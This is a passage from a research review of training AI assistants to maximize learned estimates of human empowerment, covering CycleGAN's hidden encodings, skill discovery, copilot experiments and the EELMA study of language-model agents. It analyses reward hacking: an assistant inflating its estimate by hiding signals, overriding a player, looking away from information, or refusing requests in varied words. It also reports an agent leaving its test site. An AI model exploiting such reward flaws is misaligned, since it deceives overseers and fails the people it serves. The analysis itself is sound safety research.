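The classifier's accuracy rose along with the estimates, so the researchers got useful encodings even though the information had not increased. An assistant's designers might hope for a similar benefit, because a simple critic can detect only simple links between actions and outcomes, and people may also find simple links easier to use.

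That hope depends on the same things being simple for the critic and the person. Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. The output still contained all the information in the picture, but the classifier did worse with it than with raw pixels. The hall in which no door leads to the room named on its sign likewise keeps the information but makes it harder to use.

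A more accurate critic did not produce more useful encodings. The researchers compared three critics. The most capable gave higher NWJ estimates than the simplest, so it came closer to the true value, but the encodings trained with it barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the lowest estimates and the most useful encodings, so a designer who chose a critic by its benchmark error would have picked the wrong one.

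In another experiment, the usable information may have fallen as the estimate rose. Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of each picture, so the halves shared it. The encoders could discard information but initially passed their input through almost unchanged. As the estimates rose, the encoders weakened much of the noise and became steadily harder to invert. A weakened signal still carries its information in exact arithmetic, but a real computer loses some of it to rounding. This is close to a misranking, because training moved away from encoders that preserved the shared information well.

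Suppressing noise helped with digit recognition. In a home, though, the critic might treat as noise dozens of small choices that matter to the person. If those choices made the larger ones harder to identify, an assistant could raise the estimate by suppressing the small ones.

The paper also reports a clear overestimate. InfoNCE assumes that the records in a batch are independent. When the researchers generated batches whose records all shared a random component, the InfoNCE and NWJ estimates both exceeded the true information.

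Suppose a person sets a thermostat and the log records only the resulting temperature. The setting contributes a variance of 1 to the temperature, draughts contribute 1, and the weather, which changes from day to day, contributes 9. Over many days, the setting and the temperature share only about 0.07 bits, because most of the variation in temperature comes from the weather. But if each batch comes from a single day, the weather shifts all the candidate temperatures equally and cancels out of the comparison. A critic whose score is half the setting times the temperature (both measured from their averages) then gives an InfoNCE estimate of about 0.36 bits in large batches. More variable weather would lower the true value but leave the estimate unchanged.

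The same problem applies to assistants, because it doesn't depend on who controls the signal. Replay buffers store whole episodes, and a batch with many records from a few episodes violates the assumption that the records are independent.

### Information that people cannot see

CycleGAN learns to convert between two kinds of image without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017). One network turns photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. Training requires the generated maps to look like real maps, and the second network to reconstruct each original photograph from its generated map.

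That second requirement is closely related to an information estimate, though it is not one itself. If a decoder's errors have a fixed spread, reducing its reconstruction error is the same as raising the decoder term in Barber and Agakov's bound. The maps were supposed to carry the content of the photographs in a meaningful form, as roads and buildings.

The reconstructions included details that were not visible in the maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, which reappeared in the reconstruction even though the map showed the area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank. Adding noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed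 the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal in the map.

The network that decoded the maps had adapted to this signal. Chu and colleagues could make it produce any photograph by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the required pattern became fainter as training continued.

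The map contained the hidden details, so even a perfect measurement of mutual information would have counted them. They were useless to a person reading the map, which makes this case the counterpart of irrelevant control.

An assistant can do this even though it doesn't write the message. If its policy can respond to what the person has just done, it can copy the person's choice into the recorded state. Suppose all four doors in the hall are shut, and the robot leans one millimetre north, south, east or west depending on which door the person tries. The log includes the robot's position, so the person's choice carries 2 bits of information about a later state. The person gains nothing from this and would probably never notice the robot's movement.

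It is less clear that training would find such a code. In CycleGAN, both networks learn together, and the training signal passes from one through the other, so a faint code can develop gradually. An assistant trained by reinforcement learning would have to find the code by trial and error, with a critic sensitive enough to reward the first faint version. But experiments with simulated robots show that reinforcement learning does find coarser codes.

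### Skills that barely differ

In skill discovery, the program draws a random skill z at the start of each episode and gives it to the robot's policy. A decoder, which this field calls a discriminator, then predicts z from the states the robot visits. The policy receives more reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the correct z.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested two such methods, DIAYN and DADS, on simulated robots. The four-legged robot, Ant, learned to take up different postures on the spot but did not learn to walk.

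When z is a list of numbers, a common form of the objective is

reading = constant − ½ × average of ‖z − μ(s)‖²

where μ(s) is the discriminator's guess from state s. The reading is as high as possible when the guess is right, however small the differences between states are. If a joint moves by only a hundredth of a degree for each unit of z, the discriminator can multiply the angle by a hundred. Different postures are enough, and they are easier to learn than walking.

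Training made the robots less active. After training, Ant and a running robot called HalfCheetah ended episodes closer to their starting states, on average, than robots that moved at random. Park and colleagues explain that static behaviour is more predictable, so the discriminator can recover the skill more reliably. When they used the learned skills to get HalfCheetah over hurdles, robots that had spent longer on skill discovery did worse.

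The estimates were not necessarily wrong, since a posture can identify a skill perfectly well. But control over posture was irrelevant, at least to researchers who wanted robots that could move around. When researchers let the discriminator see only the robot's position, the same methods learn to move the robot, but they neglect behaviours that don't involve going anywhere.

Even in a toy world where the state was just the agent's position, a high information estimate was a poor guide to what the agent could do beyond its training area. A version of DIAYN reached every goal in an area the size of the one it had trained on, but it reached 15 percent of goals when Park and colleagues drew them from an area eight times as wide. Their proposed method, which rewards large movements, reached 92 percent of the goals in the wider area.

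A person won't strike poses to help a discriminator, so this exact failure cannot occur with an assistant. The underlying incentive can still arise, because an assistant may influence whether the person's actions have large or small consequences. Suppose that at home a person can choose among eight chairs and always gets the one they choose. In town they can choose among eight destinations, but 10 percent of the time a bus takes them to one of the other seven. If they choose each option equally often, their choice and the outcome share 3 bits of information at home and about 2.25 bits in town. An assistant maximizing this information would therefore keep the person at home, even if its estimator were perfect.

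### Low readings in unfamiliar places

A discriminator learns from past episodes, so it guesses badly when the robot reaches somewhere new. The policy then earns a low reward, even if going there would signal the skill very well. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in a grid with four rooms and 104 states, where an agent could in principle learn 103 distinguishable skills (6.7 bits). Ordinary training never produced more than 30 (4.9 bits), and the agents barely left the room they started in.

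A bonus for visiting states on which several discriminators disagreed roughly tripled the number of skills, to about 90 in the best runs. It also raised the number in 52 of 57 Atari games. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the first skills to reach a new state use up the bonus, leaving none to attract the others.

These low estimates misranked the places, since the agents' reward put the familiar room above places that offered more. They are also harder to correct than overestimates, because they keep the policy away from the data that would correct them. An assistant that relied on a decoder could therefore keep a person in places where the decoder had already learned what the person's actions do. In a new place, ESR's reward could be too high or too low.

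Strouse and colleagues also found that replacing negative rewards with zero helped training. In an earlier version of their paper, they justified this as a tighter lower bound, but they later withdrew the argument. Replacing a negative average with zero is safe, but replacing each negative reward separately can make the estimate too high. With every door shut, the decoder that wrongly favoured one door gave an average of −0.62 bits. Setting each negative reward to zero raises that average to 0.37 bits, although the person has no influence.

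### When outcomes are partly random

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) introduced a method that can treat an agent's whole history of states and actions as its skill. In a grid of four rooms without random movement, the method reached 5.4 nats, equivalent to about 221 different destinations. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that the reward is biased when movement is partly random.

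The information between a history and its final state is the average of two sums:

Σ log [ p(action | history so far, final state) / p(action | history so far) ]

Σ log [ p(next state | history so far, action, final state) / p(next state | history so far, action) ]

The method's reward includes the sum over actions but omits the sum over next states, which is 0 in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the omitted sum is zero or positive on average, so leaving it out can only lower the estimate, and the shortfall can grow with the length of the trajectory.

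In a grid with 35 rooms and random movement, agents trained on the original reward did not reach the far rooms. Kwon added a model of the environment to supply the missing sum, and agents trained on the corrected reward reached every room. When Kwon also gave points for entering rooms, 100 for a special room and 1 for any other, only agents trained on the corrected reward found the best strategy.

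For an assistant, however, the correction could be worse than the bias. A complete history always determines its final state, so the corrected measure equals the entropy of the final state, including any part that comes from chance. For the trick floor that drops a person into a random room whichever door they try, the corrected measure is 2 bits, because the history records where the person landed. The original reward is 0, which is the person's actual influence. Counting chance may help a robot explore, but it would give an assistant a reason to make the person's life more random. ESR scores single actions, so neither Kwon's bias nor the correction applies to it directly.

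### Attempts to repair the objective

Mutual information depends on whether one can tell outcomes apart and ignores how far apart they are. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced it with a measure that also counts distance, defined as the smallest number of steps between two states. The policy's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where φ is a learned encoding that should change by at most 1 in a single step. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the total change in φ in the direction z. A robot can reach a new posture in a few steps, so posing soon stops paying, while walking steadily in one direction keeps earning reward. METRA was the first method of its kind to learn varied ways of moving from camera images, on a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid.

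A reward like METRA's also measures distance rather than usefulness, so an assistant with that reward would value a choice between two distant towns above a choice between two nearby doctors, whatever the person needed.

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued that METRA's success can still be explained by mutual information. They pointed out that METRA's program limits the change in φ only on average, while the theory requires a limit at every step. With that looser limit, the objective that trains φ is approximately a contrastive lower bound on mutual information. When they trained φ on such a bound directly, METRA performed as well as before.

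Zheng and colleagues then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which roughly matched METRA across six simulated robot tasks. The information bound consists of a score for matching pairs and a normalizing term for mismatched ones. CSF uses both to train φ but rewards the policy with the matching score alone, so the policy does not maximize the bound. When they added the normalizing term to the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. Other forms of critic were also "catastrophic for performance".

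The normalizing term keeps the estimate from exceeding the true information. Without it, doubling every encoding doubles the policy's reward but leaves the mutual information unchanged. So the reply is a good argument for using information to train encoders, but a weaker one for using an information bound as the policy's reward.

ESR similarly trains encoders on a contrastive objective and rewards a policy with the raw scores. CSF's results are encouraging about what such a design can learn to do, but they don't show that the scores are accurate, because the experiments measured how widely the robots moved and how well they reached goals. Zheng and colleagues also leave open whether CSF would work with many objects, partial observations or random outcomes, all of which an assistant in a house would face.

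*COLLIE* (2026) still describes static behaviour as a risk of maximizing mutual information, and lists Zheng and colleagues' change to the reward among the remedies. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues more broadly that mutual information does not require behaviours to be useful, natural or even very different from one another. It reviews five methods and identifies what else guides each one, such as recorded motions or rewards for climbing and leaping. Its own method uses competitive games as guidance.

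*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) adds human feedback, and *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to control chosen variables with few side effects on the rest. Both remedies rely on someone's judgement about which outcomes matter. That is a drawback for an assistant, because much of the appeal of empowerment was that it could help people without knowing what they want. The drawback may be small, since a designer can leave the lamps in the cellar out of the calculation without knowing which room the person would like to be in.

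## Experiments with assistants trained to empower people

Experiments with assistants trained to empower someone are the most direct evidence on whether an assistant can inflate its estimate of that person's empowerment. But most of them measured how well the person did at a task, not how much influence the person had. A task score can rise because the assistant does the work itself, or fall because the person uses their influence for something else.

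### Freeing a trapped person

In their gridworld with movable blocks, Du and colleagues started the simulated person trapped either in a corner or in the centre. They ran 100 trials and compared assistants that counted distinct end states, used the variance of the end states, or knew the goal:

| Assistant | Corner: success, average steps | Centre: success, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counts end states | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
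| Uses the variance | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 | 100%, 1.91 |

Du and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the variance being an inaccurate measure, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. A single failure in 100 trials is weak evidence, but the delays also support this explanation. With the variance, the person needed 68 percent more steps from the corner and 40 percent more from the centre.

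This grid has no disturbances such as wind, so the delays may come from the way variance depends on distance. Suppose a person in a corridor can reach either of two squares that are four steps apart. If both are equally likely, the variance is 4 and the person has 1 bit of influence. If the person can instead reach any of five squares in a row, all equally likely, the influence rises to 2.3 bits but the variance falls to 2. An assistant that maximized variance would wrongly choose the first arrangement.

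Counting end states may also be flawed, because the count includes the blocks' final positions as well as the person's, and only the assistant can move blocks. If the blocks move during the simulations, the estimate counts some of the assistant's influence as the person's.

### Landing a spacecraft

In Lunar Lander, the copilot earned a reward for landing at the right site, plus the variance bonus. It couldn't see the site, so it had to rely on the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues first tried it with simulated pilots, which they made by impairing a pilot that landed successfully 58 percent of the time. These are the percentages of successful landings, using the best copilot for each pilot:

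| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Only steers left and right | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The commands of the pilot that never acts are always the same, so they carry no information about where the lander goes, with or without a copilot. The bonus still raised this pilot's landing rate from 5.9 to 9.7 percent. Because the pilot's influence could not have increased, the copilot must have flown better.

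Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people. Each practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, which continued to learn as they played. People landed successfully in 33 percent of games with the bonus and 17 percent without it, a highly significant difference.

It is less clear that the bonus gave participants more control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander's movement at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The only significant difference after correction was in how strongly participants agreed that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without it). Their comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but left them less control over the left and right thrusters. Most participants could use the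 extra stability to steer to the site.

These players may have given up some influence over the next moment and gained influence over where they landed. Or the copilot may have flown better, as it did for the pilot that never acts. Landing rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Why the copilot hovered

When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Du and colleagues list this among the limitations of "assistance through pure empowerment", and there is a good argument that it comes from the objective rather than from the copilot exploiting a crude estimate. A lander on the ground can't go anywhere, so its exact empowerment is 0, whereas a lander in the air can still reach many positions. A copilot with a perfect estimator would therefore also lose reward by letting the player land.

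Suppose a landing earns 100 points, the bonus is worth 0.2 points per step, and a game lasts at most 1,000 steps, with no discounting and no penalty for running out of time. A copilot that lands after 400 steps collects 180 points, and one that hovers until the end collects 200. If the bonus is worth 0.02 points per step, landing after 400 steps earns 108 points and hovering until the end earns 20. The copilot's behaviour changes with the weight, even though the estimate is equally accurate in both cases.

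Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more general reason. A person pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of the channel, however large its capacity. A player choosing among eight landing sites therefore needs at most 3 bits. If hovering gives the player 10 bits, the other 7 don't help them land, but an assistant that maximizes capacity will still pursue those extra bits.

This explains why the copilot stayed in the air, but not why it overrode the player. If the copilot ignores every command, the player has no influence on the lander, so their exact empowerment is 0 wherever the lander is. A copilot that maximized exact empowerment would keep the lander up but let the player fly it around. The variance bonus doesn't measure whether the player is in control, so if an unskilled player keeps upsetting the lander, the copilot can earn a larger bonus by taking over.

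Hovering seems to combine two failures. Even exact empowerment favours staying in the air, but a copilot that takes control away from the player is exploiting an overestimate. Separating their contributions would require measuring the mutual information between the player's commands and the lander's later positions while the copilot is flying. Du and colleagues compared the bonus with true empowerment only on a pendulum without a copilot.

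### Larger grids and a kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested ESR against the variance method, which it calls AvE, on harder problems. In a gridworld with two blocks, ESR learned more slowly, but the two methods eventually did about equally well. Myers and colleagues also tried 5, 7 and 10 blocks. ESR did much better than AvE on the harder grids, where AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

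ESR did far worse when Myers and colleagues had the assistant choose whichever action brought the highest immediate reward, instead of also counting later rewards as the standard version does. Much of ESR's benefit therefore came from leading the person toward situations where the empowerment estimate would be high. An assistant should do this if the estimates are accurate, but the same planning would also lead it to situations where they are too high.

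The other test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, fetch ingredients, and prepare dishes. The human cook was a network trained to imitate people. Average scores were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

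The paper describes AvE as no better than random, but in Cramped Room it did much worse than random. An assistant that had learned to raise the variance in ways that hindered the cook could produce this score, but there are other explanations, so the result doesn't demonstrate inflation.

A random assistant is always moving, which is enough to keep it from blocking the way for long in a cramped kitchen. An assistant that learned to stand in the wrong place would score close to zero, whatever reward led it there. The variance might also have been so uninformative in the kitchen that the assistant learned an arbitrary habit without raising the variance. The method that inferred the cook's reward doesn't use empowerment, and it also scored well below random in the same kitchen, at 39.2.

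Measuring the variance and the cook's exact influence under both the trained assistant and the random one would help to choose between these explanations. If training raised the variance while the cook's influence fell, the assistant inflated the estimate. If the variance didn't rise, the training failed. The paper reports only task performance for AvE.

ESR's scores are evidence that learned estimates of empowerment can be used to train a useful assistant. The assistant trained on the encoders' estimates beat the random one by 21 to 40 percent in all three kitchens. But an assistant can be useful even if the estimates it was trained on are far from the true values, so the scores don't show that the estimates were accurate.

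One episode also suggests that ESR's objective and the cook's score can diverge. In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added its own onion to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret the assistant's choice as following the cook's lead, but filling the other pot might have produced a dish sooner.

### An assistant that looks away

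Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might hack its reward. They don't describe how, but ESR's formula suggests one way.

Suppose all four doors in the hall are open, and a list on the wall tells the person which room to clean next. Each room comes up equally often, and the person always follows the list. A robot that can see the list knows where the person will go, so the person's choice adds no information and ESR's average reward is 0. If the robot turns its camera away from the list, all four rooms look equally likely to it until the person chooses a door, so the average reward rises to 2 bits even though the person's situation hasn't changed.

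This could not happen in Myers and colleagues' formulation, where the person and the assistant both see the full state. It could happen with a household robot that has a movable camera.

### Learning an interface with real users

Real people took part in an experiment by Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, which trained interfaces on a learned estimate of mutual information. An interface translates a person's commands, such as mouse movements or hand gestures, into actions. If x is the command, s the current state and s′ the next one, the reward is

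I(x; (s, s′)) = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s)

The first term on the right measures how much you can learn about the command from the current state. Reddy and colleagues include it because they assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. The second term is the person's influence on the next state.

In the main experiment, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target, and the interface rotated the direction of every movement by some angle. Rotation loses no information, so the channel capacity is the same at every angle, and an assistant that maximized it would have no reason to prefer any angle. But some angles confused people and made their commands erratic.

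The method, called MIMI, adjusts the angle in a loop:

1. The person plays 10 short episodes with one angle.
2. A new critic trains on part of the resulting data, and the program uses the rest to compute a variational lower bound.
3. A search algorithm uses all the estimates so far to choose the next angle.

Each person tried at most 30 angles. Of the methods used to train assistants, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions that guarantee a lower bound, because the data always come from the current interface and the critic hasn't trained on the records used to compute the estimate. But the search favours angles whose estimates happen to be too high. Successive moments in an episode also resemble each other, so records held out from the same episodes would not really be new to the critic.

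As the search continued, the estimates rose and people kept the cursor closer to the target. Across all people and angles, the rank correlation between the estimate and performance was 0.87. This is the best evidence so far that training on a learned information estimate can help real people.

The search tended to end at either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which makes the cursor move opposite to the mouse. The hall whose signs all name the wrong rooms had the same ambiguity. A reversed mouse is a mild case because people can learn to compensate. One participant wrote that at 180 degrees they imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was hardest.

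Participants agreed much more strongly that the system had improved over time when they used MIMI than when they used random angles (5.83 against 3.33 on a seven-point scale). They also agreed more with "I felt in control" (4.92 against 4.08), but this difference was not significant. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The search also adjusted only one number and tried at most 30 values, so it had few chances to find an angle at which the critic was badly wrong. The largest interface that Reddy and colleagues trained had eight adjustable numbers and translated hand gestures into commands for Lunar Lander. Reddy was the only pilot, and after 200 games could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. Training a neural network policy with thousands of adjustable numbers could search far more widely.

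### When an accurate estimate penalizes help

Reddy and colleagues also computed the estimate for interfaces from earlier studies, using records of 540,000 time steps. The tasks included typing by eye gaze, controlling a simulated robot arm, and playing Lunar Lander. The estimate's average rank correlation with task performance was 0.43.

On one set of Lunar Lander records, however, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant in that study helped people avoid crashes by ignoring many of their commands. Their commands had little effect on the next moment, so the estimate was low. But the pilots gained influence later in the game because they were still flying. When Reddy and colleagues measured the information about a state up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation became positive.

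The critic's estimate may have been accurate here, since the pilots really did have less influence over the next moment. An assistant trained on the one-step estimate would have learned to obey every command and let the pilot crash. Du and colleagues' copilot had the opposite problem, because it received the same bonus whether or not it obeyed the player.

Reddy and colleagues had access to the true task rewards when they chose the longer horizon. They acknowledge that a designer without those rewards would need to know how far ahead the person wants to control events, and they call this the main limit on how generally the method applies. The method therefore still requires some information about people's goals, although it is meant to work without it.

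### Harm to a bystander

Even a perfect estimate of the user's empowerment would not protect bystanders, because their empowerment is not part of the assistant's reward. In the layouts where bystanders lost the most, Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that could push but not pull boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them did not help the user.

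Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment in 110 layouts. The ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The user's task reward fell significantly.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a learned estimate with the person's exact empowerment as training continues. Such a comparison would show directly whether the assistant was inflating the estimate.

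Myers and colleagues plotted ESR's estimate during training in a 5-by-5 gridworld, but didn't compare it with an exact value. Computing one should be feasible, because the grid is small and the person is simulated. The estimate soon became positive and stayed so. They also report that the objective ranks a state from which the person can reach the goal above one in which the person is trapped, so it orders at least that pair correctly.

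Yang and colleagues plotted the user's empowerment throughout training, but they estimated both empowerment and the reward from simulated runs, so the plot would not show an error common to both. Reddy and colleagues used a learned estimate with real users and compared it with task performance. Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant on text that people had already written, so the assistant could not influence the data used to estimate empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed exact capacities but did not train an assistant.

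Task performance is only a partial substitute for the exact value. Suppose an assistant's estimate rises from 1 bit to 2 in the first half of training and to 3 in the second, while the person's score improves in the first half and then levels off. The scores would look the same whether the person gained a third bit of influence that the task doesn't require or the true value stayed at 2 bits while the assistant learned to exploit the critic.

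## Measurements and training with language models

Two recent projects apply empowerment estimates to text. Song and colleagues measured how much influence language-model agents have over websites, games and software tools, and Ellis and colleagues used such estimates to train a coding assistant. Song and colleagues also compared their estimates with directly computed values, which the experiments with assistants did not do, but they measured the agent's own empowerment rather than a human's.

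### How EELMA works

Song and colleagues built EELMA to compare agents without having to write a benchmark for every task. Their hypothesis is that an agent with more influence over its environment will earn more reward on average across many goals. EELMA estimates effective empowerment from transcripts:

1. From a recorded episode, the program takes an observation, the agent's action, and an observation from a random number of steps later, with nearer ones more likely.
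2. A pretrained text encoder and a small added network turn each piece of text into a list of 32 numbers.
3. Further encoders train with InfoNCE to pick the true later observation out of 256 candidates, once from the present observation alone and once from the observation and the action together.
4. The reading is the average score with the action minus the average score without it.

The design follows ESR but uses the agent's action in place of the person's. Leftover terms in its raw scores can bias the difference. The encoder is meant to recognize when different descriptions refer to the same situation. If nearly every description is unique, a counting method finds only one action per "state", and an action that never varies carries no information.

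The agent's goal isn't part of EELMA's input, which helps explain why its readings might follow ability. If the goal changes each episode, a capable agent will take different actions from the same starting point and reliably end up in different places, so its actions carry more information about where it ends up than those of a weak agent that repeats itself. If the input included the goal, the capable agent's actions would be predictable and EELMA's reading for it would fall, just as the robot's reward fell when the robot could see the list of rooms to clean.

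### Comparison with counted values

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a gridworld with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Language models played both games from text descriptions. The researchers also counted where each action led from each state and computed the mutual information from the counts. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with these values. In the gridworld, EELMA correctly gave low values to an agent shut in by fixed boxes, higher values to one with an open route, and the highest to one that could move the boxes.

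The counted values are also estimates and, like the tallies of Yang and colleagues, can be too high for states with few visits. EELMA's estimates matched the counted values less well in size than in order. In the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's typical error for a state was 0.158 bits, more than half the average counted value of 0.295 bits.

In another test, a small language model reworded the descriptions of the states. These are the average values in bits:

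| Game | Counted | EELMA | Counted, reworded text | EELMA, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

Counting failed on the reworded text, as expected. EELMA worked well in the gridworld but missed almost all of the agent's influence in the Tower of Hanoi. By the counted values, the agent had more than twice as much influence in the Tower of Hanoi as in the gridworld, but EELMA's estimates from the reworded text wrongly put the gridworld far ahead.

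The paper's main results look better, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.127 bits on the reworded Tower of Hanoi. But the averages above differ by 0.27 bits, and a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the difference between the averages. The two results must therefore come from different data or weight the states differently.

The rewording model may have garbled some of the disk arrangements, in which case the text did contain less information. But the agent's influence on the disks was the same throughout. A chat assistant would write much of an estimator's input text, so it could raise the user's estimated empowerment by describing the same situation more clearly, much as the robot did by tidying a cluttered house.

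The encoder also limits how such an estimator could be used in training. With a frozen encoder, the typical error in the gridworld was 0.107 bits, and light fine-tuning halved it. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last two layers or the whole encoder, training collapsed. They suggest that other settings might prevent this, but an estimator that must keep learning while a policy changes its data would need to be more stable than one trained once on stored games.

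### Do higher readings go with better performance?

In the games, agents with higher estimated empowerment usually earned more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance fell too.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimate and reward was 0.39 across 16 combinations of model and website. On τ-bench, where agents act as customer-service staff and use software tools, the correlation was 0.71 across six combinations. With so few points, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 with 16 points and 0.89 with six.

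Still, EELMA did better than simpler measures. On WebArena, the entropy of the states that agents visited had a correlation of only 0.16 with reward. On τ-bench, the correlation was −0.71, because weaker models tried a wider variety of things.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Song and colleagues used discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks of the three OpenAI models (17 percent) but had the lowest estimated empowerment (0.39 bits). GPT-4o completed 14 percent, with an estimate of 0.71 bits. On the shopping site, GPT-4o again had the highest estimate but completed the fewest tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that extra influence doesn't help there because the tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

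### Invented tools

The clearest failure came from τ-bench's retail tasks. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. In the airline tasks, EELMA's empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did the reward. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 percent of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different tool calls that the system didn't support. These calls produced different error messages, and EELMA's estimates for the models were high.

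The estimates may well have been accurate. Suppose an agent invents four tools, uses each equally often, and receives an error message that repeats the tool's name. The agent's choice of tool determines which message appears, so the choice carries 2 bits of information about the next observation. Four working tools that issued refunds, changed addresses, tracked parcels and cancelled orders would also give 2 bits. The result looks like irrelevant control rather than an overestimate, although only a directly computed value could show which it is. If the smaller models did have more influence over the transcript, EELMA ranked them correctly by mutual information, but mutual information was a poor guide to ability.

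The airline and retail tasks give opposite results, so the pooled correlation of 0.71 must come mostly from the difference between the two sets. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled figure mixes a success with a failure and call it descriptive.

An assistant rewarded for a customer's empowerment could exploit the same weakness. If it refused each of eight possible requests in different words, the customer would have 3 bits of influence over the transcript, as much as if it fulfilled whichever request the customer made.

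### Leaving the test site

On WebArena's Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but its empowerment estimate was close to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues found that it left the test site in 43 of 106 trajectories (about 40 percent), more than twice as often as any other model. Most of these visits were to the real Reddit, and the others were to Reddit's help pages or a blank browser page.

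The paper calls this "jailbreaking", but also attributes it to confusion between the copy and the real site. It is inconsistent about the empowerment estimates too. In one place it describes them as artificially inflated, which suggests an overestimate, and in another it calls the agent's control "genuine but task-irrelevant". The second description fits better, because typing a web address does determine which page appears, and the real web offers far more pages than the copy.

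It is less clear how much the outside visits raised the estimate, because Song and colleagues don't report an estimate with those trajectories removed. Visiting blank pages would probably add little, since they all look the same.

No agent in these experiments was rewarded for a high EELMA estimate. The invented tools and visits to outside websites were ordinary mistakes that happened to produce high estimates. They are weak evidence about how often an agent trained with that reward would inflate the estimate, but good evidence that useless behaviour that scores highly can be easy to find. If agents were rewarded for high estimates, training would reinforce these mistakes whenever they scored higher than useful work.

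### Negative readings and the password test

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access to something important. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that the agent had to find the username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, which received no reward for logging in, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Valid password entries scored 0.21 bits on average and invalid ones −0.15, a highly significant difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor agents with such estimates.

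The negative values are a different kind of failure from the invented tools. True mutual information cannot be negative, and neither can a single action's contribution to it, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The estimates for invalid passwords were therefore at least 0.15 bits too low on average, a large error compared with the 0.21 bits estimated for valid ones. Underestimates do not inflate empowerment by themselves, but an error that varies between actions could still rank them in the wrong order.

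A reading for one action measures how much the action changes the future compared with what usually happens in that state, not how many options it opens up. Suppose three of the four doors in the hall lead to ordinary rooms, and the fourth leads to a cell that locks behind the person. If the person is equally likely to choose each door, every choice scores 2 bits, including the cell. A high score for entering a password therefore indicates that the action had unusual consequences. Determining whether it gave the agent more influence afterwards requires readings from the states that follow.

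### Training on predictable text

In their Empower method, Ellis and colleagues used an estimate of empowerment to choose an assistant's training examples, rather than training the assistant to score highly on it. They reasoned that a programmer writing routine code has little empowerment because the next few words are easy to predict. An assistant that writes those words brings the programmer sooner to a point where their choice matters.

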